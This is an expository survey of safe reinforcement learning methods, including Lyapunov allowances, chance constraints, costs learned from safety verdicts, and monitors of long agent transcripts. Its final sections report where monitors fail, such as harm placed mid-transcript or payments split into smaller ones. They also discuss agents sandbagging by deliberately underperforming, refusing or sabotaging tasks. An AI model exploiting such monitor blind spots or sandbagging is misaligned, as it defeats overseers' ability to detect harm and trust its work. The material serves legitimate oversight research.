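Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to split a limit on expected cost into conditions that depend only on the current state. They use a *Lyapunov function*, a tool from control theory that engineers use to show that a system keeps losing energy and settles down.

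Here the function *L* gives each state *x* an allowance, *L*(*x*), for all the cost still to come, including the cost of being in *x*. It has to meet three conditions:

1. *L* is never negative, and it is zero once the episode is over.
2. At the starting state, *L* is at most the limit *d*.
3. At every state *x*, the cost of *x* plus the average value of *L* at the next state is at most *L*(*x*).

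The third condition depends on the policy, because the choice of action affects which state comes next. Any policy that meets it at every state keeps the expected total within the limit. The allowance at the start covers the cost of the first state plus the average allowance at the second. The allowance at the second state covers the cost there plus the average allowance at the third, and so on until the episode ends and the allowance is zero. Writing *x*(*t*) for the state at step *t*, this gives a chain of inequalities:

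*L*(start) ≥ average of [*c*(1) + *L*(*x*(2))] ≥ average of [*c*(1) + *c*(2) + *L*(*x*(3))] ≥ … ≥ average of [*c*(1) + … + *c*(*T*)].

The average total is therefore at most *L*(start), which is at most *d*. This is the same kind of induction as Lamport and Schneider's invariants, except that it bounds an average instead of proving a fact about each run.

Suppose the robot's starting state adds 1 to the safety total and has an allowance of 5. The robot can go on to a path with an allowance of 3 or a short cut with an allowance of 6. The path satisfies the condition, because 1 + 3 = 4. Always taking the short cut does not, because 1 + 6 = 7. But the robot may take the short cut on one trip in three, since 1 + (2/3 × 3) + (1/3 × 6) = 5. Trips by the short cut can then average a total of 7, which is over the limit, while the average over all trips stays within it.

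### Where the allowances come from

To construct *L*, Chow and colleagues start from a *baseline policy* that stays within the limit. One candidate is the policy with the lowest possible safety cost, such as one that makes a robot take the longest detour around every obstacle. If that policy exceeds the limit on average, every other policy will too.

The baseline's expected future cost from each state meets all three conditions, so it can serve as *L*. But it leaves the agent little room to improve. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance at each state, taken from the part of the limit that the baseline does not use.

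In the simplest version the extra allowance is the same at every state:

extra allowance per step = (limit − baseline's expected total cost) ÷ baseline's expected number of steps.

If the limit is 5 and the baseline's episodes average 20 steps and a total safety cost of 3, the extra allowance is (5 − 3) ÷ 20 = 0.1 per step. The new *L* at a state is the safety cost expected under the baseline from there to the end of the episode, plus 0.1 for each expected remaining step. At the start, *L* is 3 + (20 × 0.1) = 5, which is the limit.

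The local condition then means that, at each state, the average value of *L* at the next state may be at most 0.1 higher under the new policy than under the baseline. This is safer than letting the agent use 0.1 more of the limit than the baseline at every step, because an agent could get round that rule by taking 100 steps where the baseline takes 20. Under the local condition, delay also uses up the allowance, because *L* is larger at states from which the baseline would need more steps.

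If the expected length is hard to calculate, Chow and colleagues suggest dividing by the maximum length instead. This keeps the guarantee but restricts the agent more. With a maximum of 200 steps, the extra allowance in the example falls to 0.01, a tenth of its previous value.

The allowance can differ between states, as long as the allowances, each multiplied by how often the baseline visits that state, add up to no more than the unused 2. Chow and colleagues also considered choosing the allowances to make their unweighted sum as large as possible. This gives the entire unused 2 to the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline passes through that state once in ten episodes, its allowance is 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20.

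The agent improves its policy within the allowances, then recalculates the allowances using the improved policy as the new baseline. Chow and colleagues prove that if the first baseline is safe and the agent knows exactly how the environment works, every later policy is safe and earns at least as much reward as the one before. They can guarantee that the allowed policies include an optimal one only if the baseline is already close enough to optimal, which is hard to verify because nobody knows the optimal policy in advance.

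In large or unfamiliar environments, the agent has to estimate *L* with neural networks, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a motor, and tested it on a real robot. They claim safety throughout training only if errors in the networks are ignored, and they add a safeguard that lowers the safety cost when such errors cause a violation. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, still consider it an open problem to keep such guarantees valid when networks supply the estimates or conditions change after training.

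### How much freedom the allowances leave

Chow and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 25 × 25 squares, much like the yard. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach a goal on the far side within 200 moves. Each move subtracts 1 from its score, and reaching the goal adds 1,000. The agent incurs a safety cost of 1 each time it is on an obstacle, and the expected total safety cost must be at most 5. On 5% of moves, the agent slips to a random neighbouring square. They varied the share of squares with obstacles from 0 to 50% and averaged the results over 20 trials.

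They compared it with two simpler ways of turning the overall limit into local ones. The *step-wise surrogate* divides the limit equally among the maximum number of steps, so the expected cost of the next square may never exceed 5 ÷ 200 = 0.025. An agent that chooses to move onto an obstacle gets there at least 95% of the time, so the move has an expected cost of at least 0.95, or 38 times the cap. The agent can therefore almost never choose an obstacle, even though the overall limit allows five per trip on average. Even the agent's safest move can exceed the cap because of slips. If a slip is equally likely in each of the four directions, that move has an expected cost of 0.0375 when there are obstacles on three sides.

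The *super-martingale surrogate* replaces the expected cost with an upper bound that is easier to calculate. If an action's expected cost is below the limit, the surrogate raises it to the limit before averaging over actions. An action below the limit therefore cannot offset one above it, whereas in the earlier example the path offset the short cut.

Both surrogates produced safe policies, but these earned little more than the cautious baseline they started from. Safe policy iteration, one version of the Lyapunov method, stayed within the limit and performed well at every density of obstacles. Safe value iteration, another version, also stayed within the limit and came close to the optimum when obstacles were sparse, but numerical instability made it perform worse as they became denser.

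The researchers also tried the standard *Lagrangian* method, which penalizes the agent for each unit that counts toward the safety limit and adjusts the penalty until the average meets the limit. It usually came close to the optimum but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser.

A grid this simple can be solved exactly, but that takes longer than safe policy iteration. On a larger 60 × 60 grid, the exact method took over 9,500 seconds, while safe policy iteration took about 1,500 seconds (about 60 rounds of roughly 25 seconds each).

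In another test, with safety limits of 1 and 5, the agent had to learn how the environment worked from experience. It started from a random policy that was not necessarily safe. Once the Lyapunov algorithms found a safe policy, all their later policies stayed safe, while the Lagrangian method was more likely to break the limit during training.

The experiment is good evidence that equal caps can waste most of a safety budget, because the caps and the Lyapunov conditions enforced the same overall limit in the same environment. It is weaker evidence of how much would be lost elsewhere. Chow and colleagues plot the returns without giving exact figures, and a grid with a known cost for every square is far simpler than the settings where strict limits keep deployed agents from doing useful work.

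### The chance of one disaster

Some harms don't add up in this way. If an agent destroys the only copy of a database, whether it would try to do so again later matters little. The developer then wants to limit the probability that the disaster ever happens. Researchers call this limit a *joint chance constraint*.

Small risks at each step build up quickly. If each step independently has a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through *n* steps without one is 0.95ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is 48.7% after 13 steps, 51.2% after 14, and over 99% after 100. A judge that passes any step with a risk of up to 5% would therefore pass every step of a 100-step episode that is almost certain to include a disaster.

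*Boole's inequality* gives a way to split the limit. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(*A* or *B*) ≤ P(*A*) + P(*B*).

If the probabilities of being in an unsafe state at steps 1 to *T* add up to no more than δ, the chance of ever being in one during those steps is also at most δ. This holds even if the steps aren't independent. Splitting a total risk of 5% equally across 500 steps would allow 0.01% per step.

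The sum of these probabilities is also the expected number of unsafe steps. A developer can therefore give each unsafe step a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0, and limit the expected total to δ. This turns the joint chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint, which existing algorithms can handle.

Boole's inequality overstates the risk, but only slightly when the risks are small. For 14 independent steps with a 5% risk each, it gives 70% when the true figure is 51%. With a 0.1% risk each, it gives 1.4% when the true figure is 1.39%.

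### Allocating the risk

Dividing a safety limit equally among steps is wasteful if the danger is concentrated in a few of them. A spacecraft landing on Mars may face almost no risk for most of the descent and a great deal at touchdown. *Risk allocation* means deciding how much of the overall limit each step gets, according to a Tech Briefs summary of work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that finds the split automatically. It sets a penalty for each unsafe step and calculates the policy that performs best after penalties are counted. If the expected number of unsafe steps is above the limit, the method raises the penalty, and if there is room to spare, it lowers it. The search typically takes 10 to 30 rounds. Because the penalty is the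 same for every unsafe step, the policy takes risks only where they improve performance the most.

In one test, a vehicle had 50 steps to cross a map with obstacles. With a permitted risk of 10%, the planned route went through a narrow gap. With 1% or 0.1%, it went through a wider gap, and with 0.01% it took a longer way round.

Ono and colleagues also measured how cautious the method was on another map, using 10,000 simulated runs for each limit.

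| Permitted risk | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the step risks | 8.70% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| Share of simulated runs that failed | 8.05% | 0.81% | 0.06% |

The step risks add up to less than the permitted risk because the search cannot always find a policy that uses the whole limit. The share of runs that failed is lower still because Boole's inequality overstates the risk. Both gaps are small, but the 0.06% failure rate comes from only about six failures and could easily have been double or half that by chance.

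Sometimes the search leaves much more of the permitted risk unused. In a simulated Mars landing on real terrain, the aim was to land safely and then drive as little as possible to reach places of scientific interest. With a permitted risk of 1%, the method aimed near one of these places, for an expected drive of 638 metres. With 0.1%, it switched to a safer site near another, which added only 7 metres to the expected drive. The sum of the step risks fell to 0.016%, less than a sixth of the limit. No penalty on risk produced a policy with a risk close to 0.1%.

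### Conditions that are sufficient but not equivalent

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) gives a related result for training robots. It assigns a penalty of 1 − δ/*T* to each unsafe step and −δ/*T* to each safe one, so the total over *T* steps equals the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. By Boole's inequality, the chance of ever being unsafe is then also at most δ. The negative penalties cause no problem here because the constraint applies only to the expected total.

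They credit earlier work by Paternain and colleagues for the version without discounting, and they add a bound on how much discounting weakens the guarantee. The bound matters because discounting worked better in their experiments. For an episode of 500 steps and a permitted risk of 5%, their formula gives a guaranteed limit of about 6.5% when the discount is 0.1% per step. At 1% per step, it gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Mestres and colleagues show that a developer can restore the original limit by tightening the constraint, though this leaves the agent less freedom.

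Each of these conditions is enough to keep a policy within the risk limit, but each also excludes some policies that are within it. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of sliding into a ditch, and once there it stays for ten steps. Its chance of ever being in the ditch is 1%, which is within a limit of 5%. But the expected number of unsafe steps is 10 × 1% = 0.1, twice the 0.05 that the constraint allows, so the method would reject the policy.

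Chow and colleagues close this gap in an appendix by adding a marker to the agent's state that records whether the agent has already entered an unsafe area. They count the cost only on the first entry. An episode then costs 1 if the agent is ever unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the expected total equals the probability of ever being unsafe. The robot in the example has an expected cost of 0.01 and meets the limit.

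## Learning step-level costs from verdicts on longer stretches

A robot that loses a point for each obstacle has a known cost at every step, but often nobody can write such a cost down. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, where a formula would have to cover every aggressive lane change and risky overtaking manoeuvre and account for all the nearby traffic. A person who watches the drive can still say whether it was safe, so researchers collect verdicts on stretches of behaviour and use them to train a model that estimates a cost for each step.

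The difficulty is working out which steps caused a verdict, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. Suppose a judge labels a stretch of 100 steps "unsafe". If one step was at fault, there are 100 candidates. If a combination of two steps was at fault, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If a running total passed its limit, every step that added to it was partly responsible. The label is the same in all three cases. A learning method can narrow the possibilities by comparing many labelled stretches, but it must also assume something about how verdicts depend on steps, and this assumption limits the kinds of harm it can learn.

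### Labelling segments

In Chirra and colleagues' method, the evaluator, a person or a program, first sees a whole trajectory. The method then splits it into consecutive segments of *k* steps, and the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it. The researchers chose this rule because they expected people to be less consistent if they had to count unsafe states or rely on their own judgement.

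A neural network estimates the probability *p* that each step is safe. Under the labelling rule, a segment is safe only if all its steps are, so

P(segment is safe) = *p*(1) × *p*(2) × … × *p*(*k*).

The standard way to train the network is to minimise −log P over the safe segments and −log(1 − P) over the unsafe ones. This fails when segments are long. If the network gives each of 500 steps a 90% chance of being safe, their product P is about 10⁻²³. The predicted probability that the segment is unsafe is then almost 1, so an "unsafe" label provides almost no training signal. When Chirra and colleagues tried this loss on whole trajectories, the training signal quickly vanished or exploded.

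They therefore changed the loss for unsafe segments, replacing 1 − *p*(1) × … × *p*(*k*) with (1 − *p*(1)) × … × (1 − *p*(*k*)). The loss for one segment becomes:

- −[log *p*(1) + … + log *p*(*k*)] if the segment is safe
- −[log(1 − *p*(1)) + … + log(1 − *p*(*k*))] if it is unsafe.

This amounts to copying the segment's label to each of its steps and training an ordinary classifier on single steps. The new loss is never smaller than the original, so reducing it also limits how large the original can be.

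The copied label is wrong for a safe step whenever another step in its segment is unsafe. Unsafe steps always get the right label, because any segment that contains one is unsafe. With enough data, the best estimate of *p* for a step is the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments, and the method treats the step as unsafe if this share is below half. If a car's approach to a difficult junction appears in 30 safe segments and 70 unsafe ones, the estimate is 0.3, so the method penalises the approach even if the only mistakes happen at the junction.

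If the labels are correct and cover every state, these errors can only make the learned cost too high, so an agent that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. In practice the network has to generalise from a limited number of labels, and the guarantee does not cover errors in that generalisation.

### How long a segment should be

Shorter segments lead to fewer wrong labels, but only one-step segments are sure to remove them all. Shorter segments also require more labels, from one for a whole 1,000-step trajectory to 1,000 if the evaluator judges every step. To save labels, the method shows the evaluator only trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states.

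Chirra and colleagues used whole episodes as segments where they could and single steps in the harder tasks. In some tasks a robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so a verdict on a long segment gives little idea of where the collision happened. In the driving tasks, an untrained agent drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving no safe ones for comparison.

The table gives results for four simulated tasks. In Point Circle, a robot circles a central point without leaving a permitted strip. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot moves forward as fast as it can under a speed limit. In Point Goal, a robot reaches a target while avoiding obstacles, and in Point Push, it pushes a block to the target while avoiding them. Figures in brackets come from the best run of a standard algorithm that knew the true cost.

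| Task | Steps per label | Labels per training run | Reward | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 36.4 (45.3) | 1.9% of steps unsafe (0.4%) |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,783 (2,947) | 0.05% of steps unsafe (0.16%) |
| Point Goal | 1 | 7.9 million | 24.7 (26.2) | Cost of 35.1 against a limit of 40 (34.2) |
| Point Push | 1 | 6.4 million | 2.7 (6.0) | Cost of 30.5 against a limit of 35 (26.1) |

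A script produced the millions of labels from the true cost. No person could supply that many, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human labels would be noisier. The results for Point Circle and Walker2d are more encouraging because they required only a few thousand verdicts on whole episodes, which a person could plausibly give.

The method can also stay too cautious. If it wrongly marks an area as unsafe, the agent stays away and never collects the labels that would correct the mistake, whereas the agent does enter areas wrongly marked as safe, and the evaluator's labels soon correct those mistakes. Raising the cost limit to compensate increased the reward in one task, but nobody knows in advance how far the limit can rise before the agent becomes unsafe.

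### Why this rule cannot express a budget

The labelling rule assumes that harm comes from single bad steps, but an agent can exceed the $500 limit on refunds without taking one. No $40 refund is wrong in itself, so an evaluator who follows the rule labels every segment safe, even in an episode with twenty such refunds totalling $800, and the learned cost of a refund is zero.

Suppose the evaluator ignores the rule and labels the $800 episode unsafe. The network's only inputs are the current state and action, so unless the state includes the running total, it treats every $40 refund alike. If such refunds appear mostly in safe segments, the method permits all of them, and if they appear mostly in unsafe ones, it penalises all of them, so either way it fails to enforce a $500 limit.

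Point Goal does have a budget that requires the average cost to stay below 40. But the researchers supplied this number, and each unit of cost is a collision that the evaluator already considers unsafe. The method can limit how often an agent does something bad, but it can't learn that too many harmless steps add up to harm. Adding the running total to the state, as Sootla and colleagues did with the remaining budget, would solve this if someone already knew what to count.

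### Learning from history

The network that Low and Kumar trained uses a summary of earlier steps, so it can score the thirteenth refund differently from the first. For each task, they collected about 400,000 trajectories from an agent learning without a safety constraint. A script labelled these trajectories, and some shorter segments within them, as safe or unsafe.

At each step the network outputs a log probability, which is zero or negative. The sum of these scores is the log probability that the whole trajectory is safe, so one very low score is enough to make the trajectory look unsafe. The network classified 97–99% of trajectories correctly in most tasks. One task had the rule that a robot could spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone.

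Low and Kumar then used the scores to train agents, aiming for at least 90% of trajectories to obey the true rule. Their learning curves show the agents reaching safe policies with good rewards, while an unconstrained agent got higher rewards but broke the rules. Low and Kumar give no exact figures for reward or safety in these tests.

They define a trajectory as safe exactly when all its segments are safe. Half of this is trivially true, because a trajectory is one of its own segments. The other half, that every segment of a safe trajectory is safe, is a real restriction. A spending limit satisfies it, since an episode with at most $500 of refunds has no part with more. But a rule that payments need prior approval can violate it. If the agent gets approval at step 10 and makes a payment at step 30, the episode is safe, while steps 11 to 30 on their own are unsafe because they contain a payment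 without approval.

Even the safe-zone rule fits the definition only if the script always divides the number of steps outside the zone by 20, however short the segment. A robot may spend three of any 20 steps outside, but if the script divided by the segment's length, a segment made up of just those three steps would count as outside 100% of the time.

The network could learn the approval rule that the definition excludes, because it can give a payment a good score after an approval and a bad one without it. But no score can be positive, so adding steps never makes a trajectory look safer, and the network can't learn that a later repair undoes harm.

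### Rules written in English

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, give the model the rule in English. Their rules for a grid world cover both budget-style and combination harm. They include limits on how often an agent may touch lava, bans on stepping on grass after lava, and budgets of health points that different hazards use up at different rates.

The training data came from an agent that explored at random and a program that described the rules each trajectory broke. One network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a rule. Training makes the two lists similar when the trajectory breaks the rule, so high similarity signals a violation. In a test on pairs of trajectories and rules, the model found 98% of violations, but about one in five of its alarms was false.

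A second part of the model predicts a cost for each step before the violation. It also predicts a total cost for the episode from the text of the rule, and learns to make the step costs add up to that total. Nothing outside the model determines what the total should be, so this process only trains the two predictions to agree. Evidence that the step costs are useful has to come from the agents trained on them.

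In the grid world, an episode ends as soon as the agent breaks its rule. With one standard algorithm, agents trained on a hand-written cost broke the rule in 61% of episodes, while agents trained on the learned costs broke it in 28%, with almost the same reward (2.70 against 2.71). Without the step costs, agents broke the rule in 56% of episodes. In a robot navigation task with another algorithm, the learned costs reduced violations from 35% to 11%, with almost no change in reward.

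The hand-written cost was accurate, but the agent received it only when it broke the rule. The learned costs helped because the agent received them earlier. With a third algorithm in the grid world, however, agents had slightly more violations with step costs than without (48% against 43%), though they earned nearly twice the reward. A violation rate of 28% is also still far from safe.

Early warnings can also penalise harmless behaviour. For a rule against stepping on grass after lava, the model penalised the agent for stepping on lava, which the rule allows. This discourages the first step in the harmful combination, but it also penalises an agent that never steps on grass.

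### Learning when a limit was passed

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) learns from labels that record only whether a violation has happened yet. The method is given neither the cost of a step nor the limit. It assumes that a violation can't be undone. This assumption is weaker than the earlier definition by Low and Kumar, because it allows an approval to make a later payment safe.

At each step, a network with a memory outputs a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the estimated probability that the agent has not yet broken the rule. For the $500 limit, a well-trained network would give the first twelve $40 refunds factors close to 1 and the thirteenth a factor close to 0. Later refunds would get factors close to 1, because they hardly change the probability.

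The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, so a factor of 1 has a cost of 0 and a factor of 0.05 has a cost of about 3. The total cost is the sum of the step costs, so an ordinary algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes can use them. If the developer wants at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable, the average total cost may be at most −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

Meeting this limit is enough to meet the target, but the limit is stricter than necessary, because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Suppose the network gives 95% of episodes a probability of 1 and the other 5% a probability of 0.05, which is a cost of about 3 per episode. The average probability is about 95%, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, which is over the limit.

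The method assigns the cost to the refund that crosses the limit, not to the twelve earlier refunds that used up the budget. That refund is the right place to stop the agent, but the learned costs don't explain how the agent reached the limit. Low and colleagues caution that these costs are a useful substitute for training and do not recover the true costs. In simulations where the true costs were known, the learned costs tended to peak near the step where the total passed the limit.

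The method can learn from one label per episode, but in the main experiments a script gave a label every 20 steps in the longer tasks and every five in the shorter ones. Because the label can change only once, these labels show which short stretch contains the violation. The main results therefore don't show how well the method works from whole-episode verdicts alone.

Low and colleagues tested their agents on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden limit of 25 on total cost. The agents' average cost was below the limit in all 12. A standard algorithm that was given the true costs and the limit exceeded the limit in five. The table shows the average reward, then the average cost, for three of the tasks. Chirra and colleagues' method was given the limit but had to learn the costs.

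| Task | Costs and limit known | Chirra and colleagues | Low and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle, easier version | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

The newer method achieved higher reward than the older one in six of the eight tasks where both ran. It also used fewer labelled trajectories in six of the eight. On Walker2d, the older method was safer and achieved higher reward. When Low and colleagues capped labelled trajectories at 1,000 per run, average costs stayed below 25 in all 12 tasks, but the reward on Walker2d fell from 2,211 to 1,657.

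They also ran a small study in which a person labelled 100 trajectories per training run by whether a simulated robot fell over. Their agents fell less often than those trained with the older method. But a fall is a single bad event, so the study gives no evidence about human labels for budgets.

### Estimating risk before an episode ends

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language-model agents, but it is a separate method from TraCeS, by another team. TraCeS estimates whether a violation has already happened and uses that estimate to train an agent. TRACES is mainly a monitor, and it estimates the chance that the finished episode will be unsafe, which can be high before the agent has done any harm.

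Each training episode has a single label. A second language model reads the transcript, and the method compares that model's internal activations at each of the agent's actions with eight learned patterns. A network with a memory tracks changes from one action to the next and outputs a risk estimate after every step.

Training combines three aims. The final risk should match the episode's label. In a safe episode, the risk should stay low throughout, while in an unsafe one it should be high late on, with little pressure on the early steps. The weight on step *t* of an unsafe episode with *T* steps is

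*w*(*t*) = [(*t*/*T* − ρ) / (1 − ρ)]^γ,

or zero if *t*/*T* is below ρ. The constants ρ and γ control when the weight starts to grow and how sharply. Lastly, the risk in an unsafe episode should be higher at a later step than at an earlier one.

Li and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones on 200 test episodes from ATBench, a collection of labelled agent transcripts. One copied the episode's label to every step, much as Chirra and colleagues did with segments. The other scored each step without a memory and combined the highest scores, which comes close to assuming that some single step is bad. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

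| Method | Unsafe episodes flagged before the end | Safe episodes flagged before the end | Unsafe episodes flagged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41 of 99 | 13 of 101 | 91 of 99 |
| Label copied to every step | 86 of 99 | 66 of 101 | 95 of 99 |
| Steps scored without a memory | 23 of 99 | 1 of 101 | 61 of 99 |

Copying the label produced early warnings mostly by flagging everything. Scoring steps separately produced almost no early false alarms but missed 38 unsafe episodes even at the end, which suggests that many of them could be recognised only from several steps together. The full method fell between the two, but it still caught fewer than half of the unsafe episodes before they ended, and its final verdicts wrongly flagged 21 of the 101 safe ones.

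In one unsafe episode, the agent collected business information, stored personal details in a customer database, used access tokens, and set up a payment without asking for confirmation. The estimated risk rose sharply at step 6, before the payment. That gives a person time to step in, but it doesn't show that step 6 was wrong. An episode with the same first six steps might have been safe if the agent had asked for confirmation.

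The episodes in ATBench average only nine turns, so these results provide little evidence about runs of hundreds of steps. The risk estimates also depend on the training data. Li and colleagues measured how often a model assigned a higher risk to an unfinished unsafe episode than to an unfinished safe one. Guessing would give 50%. On a separate set of security episodes, a model trained on similar episodes scored 97%, but one trained on ATBench scored 70%.

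## Reading a transcript in chunks or all at once

Language models overlook things in long texts, so a monitor that reads a short chunk may catch a harmful step that it would have missed in the full transcript, but it cannot detect harm whose parts lie in different chunks. A judge that never made mistakes would do at least as well with the whole transcript as with part of it, because it could ignore whatever did not matter.

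### Three ways to read

Suppose a transcript is 500,000 tokens long. A monitor can read it in one pass after the episode ends and give a single verdict. It can also read ten chunks of 50,000 tokens, score each without seeing the others, and *pool* the ten scores into a verdict on the episode. Or it can start from the beginning at every check, reading the first 50,000 tokens, then the first 100,000, and so on up to 500,000. Each of these pieces is a *prefix* of the transcript.

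One pass and separate chunks both read 500,000 tokens, apart from the monitor's own instructions, which it needs again for every chunk. Ten prefixes come to

50,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 50,000 × 55 = 2.75 million tokens,

or 5.5 times as many. In general, *m* evenly spaced checks of this kind read (*m* + 1)/2 times the length of the transcript. A developer can save tokens by checking less often, but harm can then go unnoticed for longer. With ten checks, the agent may produce almost 50,000 more tokens between a harmful step and the next verdict.

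| Design | Tokens read | Verdicts | Steps the monitor can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 500,000 | One, at the end | Any |
| Separate chunks | 500,000 | Every 50,000 tokens | Those in the same chunk |
| Growing prefixes | 2.75 million | Every 50,000 tokens | Any so far |

Pooling the chunk scores does not recover the information lost by splitting the transcript. Taking the highest score or the sum ignores the order of the chunks, so neither method can enforce a rule such as "no email after reading the file".

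### Accuracy on very long transcripts

The case for chunks depends on how much accuracy a monitor loses when it reads more at once. *Classifier context rot*, from May 2026, measured this for coding agents, whose transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens. Earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens. The researchers tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a prompt similar to one that Anthropic uses to monitor finished transcripts. They adjusted the prompt's wording for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts.

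One test used transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall, taken from a collection called MonitorBench and padded with harmless activity from real coding sessions. Another test used a harmless session with an obviously harmful command added to one of the agent's actions.

In the MonitorBench test, models missed 2 to 30 times as many cases after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. These ratios don't give the miss rates, but a rate can't exceed 100%, so a model whose misses rose thirtyfold must have missed at most about 3% of cases without that added activity. That model would have looked almost perfect in a test that used only short transcripts.

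Monitors did worst when the harm was in the middle of the transcript. For a model that answered without reasoning first, adding 500,000 tokens before the harmful transcript and 100,000 after it reduced recall to 5% per transcript. Opus 4.6 lost much less recall when it could reason at length before answering. More reasoning usually raised recall, but not for every model in every test.

The effect of position helps explain why repeated checks worked. The researchers cut transcripts off after different actions and gave the monitor everything up to the cut. When a check comes soon after a harmful action, that action is near the end of the text, where monitors notice it more easily. More frequent checks therefore caught more, so rereading the earlier text at each check can improve accuracy as well as produce earlier verdicts.

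The researchers also tried a method that takes less compute, inserting a reminder to look for harmful actions after every tool call in the transcript. This helped monitors find the obvious commands, but not the subtler firewall cases when there were 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. After extra training on synthetic examples of obvious commands, GPT-4.1 became much better at spotting similar ones but showed no statistically significant improvement on the padded MonitorBench transcripts.

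In all these tests, the harm fell within a stretch short enough to fit in a single chunk. The results suggest that shorter readings help detect single bad steps and compact patterns. They provide no evidence about harm spread over a whole episode, which the researchers thought might be even harder to detect. The tests used prefixes rather than separate chunks, so they support chunking only indirectly. All three developers have since released newer models, whose performance may drop less on long transcripts.

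### Differences between monitors

Long inputs also cause problems in other tasks. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) gave models deliberately simple tasks, such as copying a series of repeated words, and varied only the length of the input. The models became less reliable as the input grew, often unevenly.

Some monitors become unreliable far below 800,000 tokens. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made matched harmful and harmless versions of transcripts in which an agent reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends, and then pays them. They asked the monitor to rate each version from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The gap between the average ratings shows how well the monitor tells the two apart. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read whole transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, the gap was close to zero. In transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, monitors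 sometimes went beyond missing the difference and rated the harmless versions as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

The gap shrank most for two kinds of harm. One was a payment to a slightly wrong address, which the monitor could recognise only by comparing it with the right address elsewhere in the transcript. The other was a forbidden payment that the agent split into several smaller ones, a budget-style harm. A monitor that reads everything has the information to catch both, but it may fail to connect it. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge 80–100% of the split-payment transcripts, depending on their length, often apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering.

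Other monitors perform well on longer transcripts, at least on a simple task. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked models whether an AI service had revealed one customer's data to another. Each transcript stated a value, such as a delivery address, and Xu chose the values so that a single transcript did not show whose data it was. A monitor had to compare two runs of the same request, with the other customer's data changed between them. If the stated value also changed, the service had used data it should not have.

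Xu gave seven models both runs and this rule, and lengthened the transcripts from 2 turns to 64 by adding unrelated work. Xu measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of leaks a monitor blocks and the share of clean responses it approves, so guessing scores 50%. Two models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points and ended barely better than chance. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average over all seven fell smoothly with length, although no individual model's accuracy did.

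According to Xu, nothing in the two models' results on short transcripts predicted the collapse, so a developer has to test the particular monitor on transcripts as long as those it will judge. The results from the five stable models are only mildly reassuring, because the task was to find one value in each of two texts and compare them, and 64 turns is short for an agent that works for hours.

When Xu showed the monitors only one run, they scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. They could not have done better by reading the transcript differently, because it did not contain the answer.

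### Chunks against a single pass

A small experiment in 2026 compared reading transcripts in chunks with reading them in a single pass. It used 553 transcripts from MALT, a labelled collection of agent runs from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agent behaved normally in 293 of them and was *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than it could, in the other 260. No transcript was longer than 150,000 tokens.

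The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model with a context window of a million tokens. It gave scores from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold for a flag. In the single pass, it scored the whole transcript at once. In the chunked version, it scored each run of 20 consecutive messages separately, and the episode got the highest of these scores.

| What the agent did | Share of the single pass's misses that chunks caught |
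|---|---|
| Solved only part of the problem | About 93% |
| Imitated a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refused to do the work | About 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | Few |
| Reasoned about unnecessary aspects of the task | None (both missed all 53) |
| Gave up with resources left | None (both missed all 17) |

The percentages are shares of what the single pass missed, so they are not recall. Neither version caught the two categories that make up 70 of the 260 sandbagging transcripts, so neither could have had per-episode recall above 73%.

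Chunking brought these gains with almost no drawbacks. The single pass did better on only one transcript, and the chunked monitor raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts. Given that sample size, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1% per episode.

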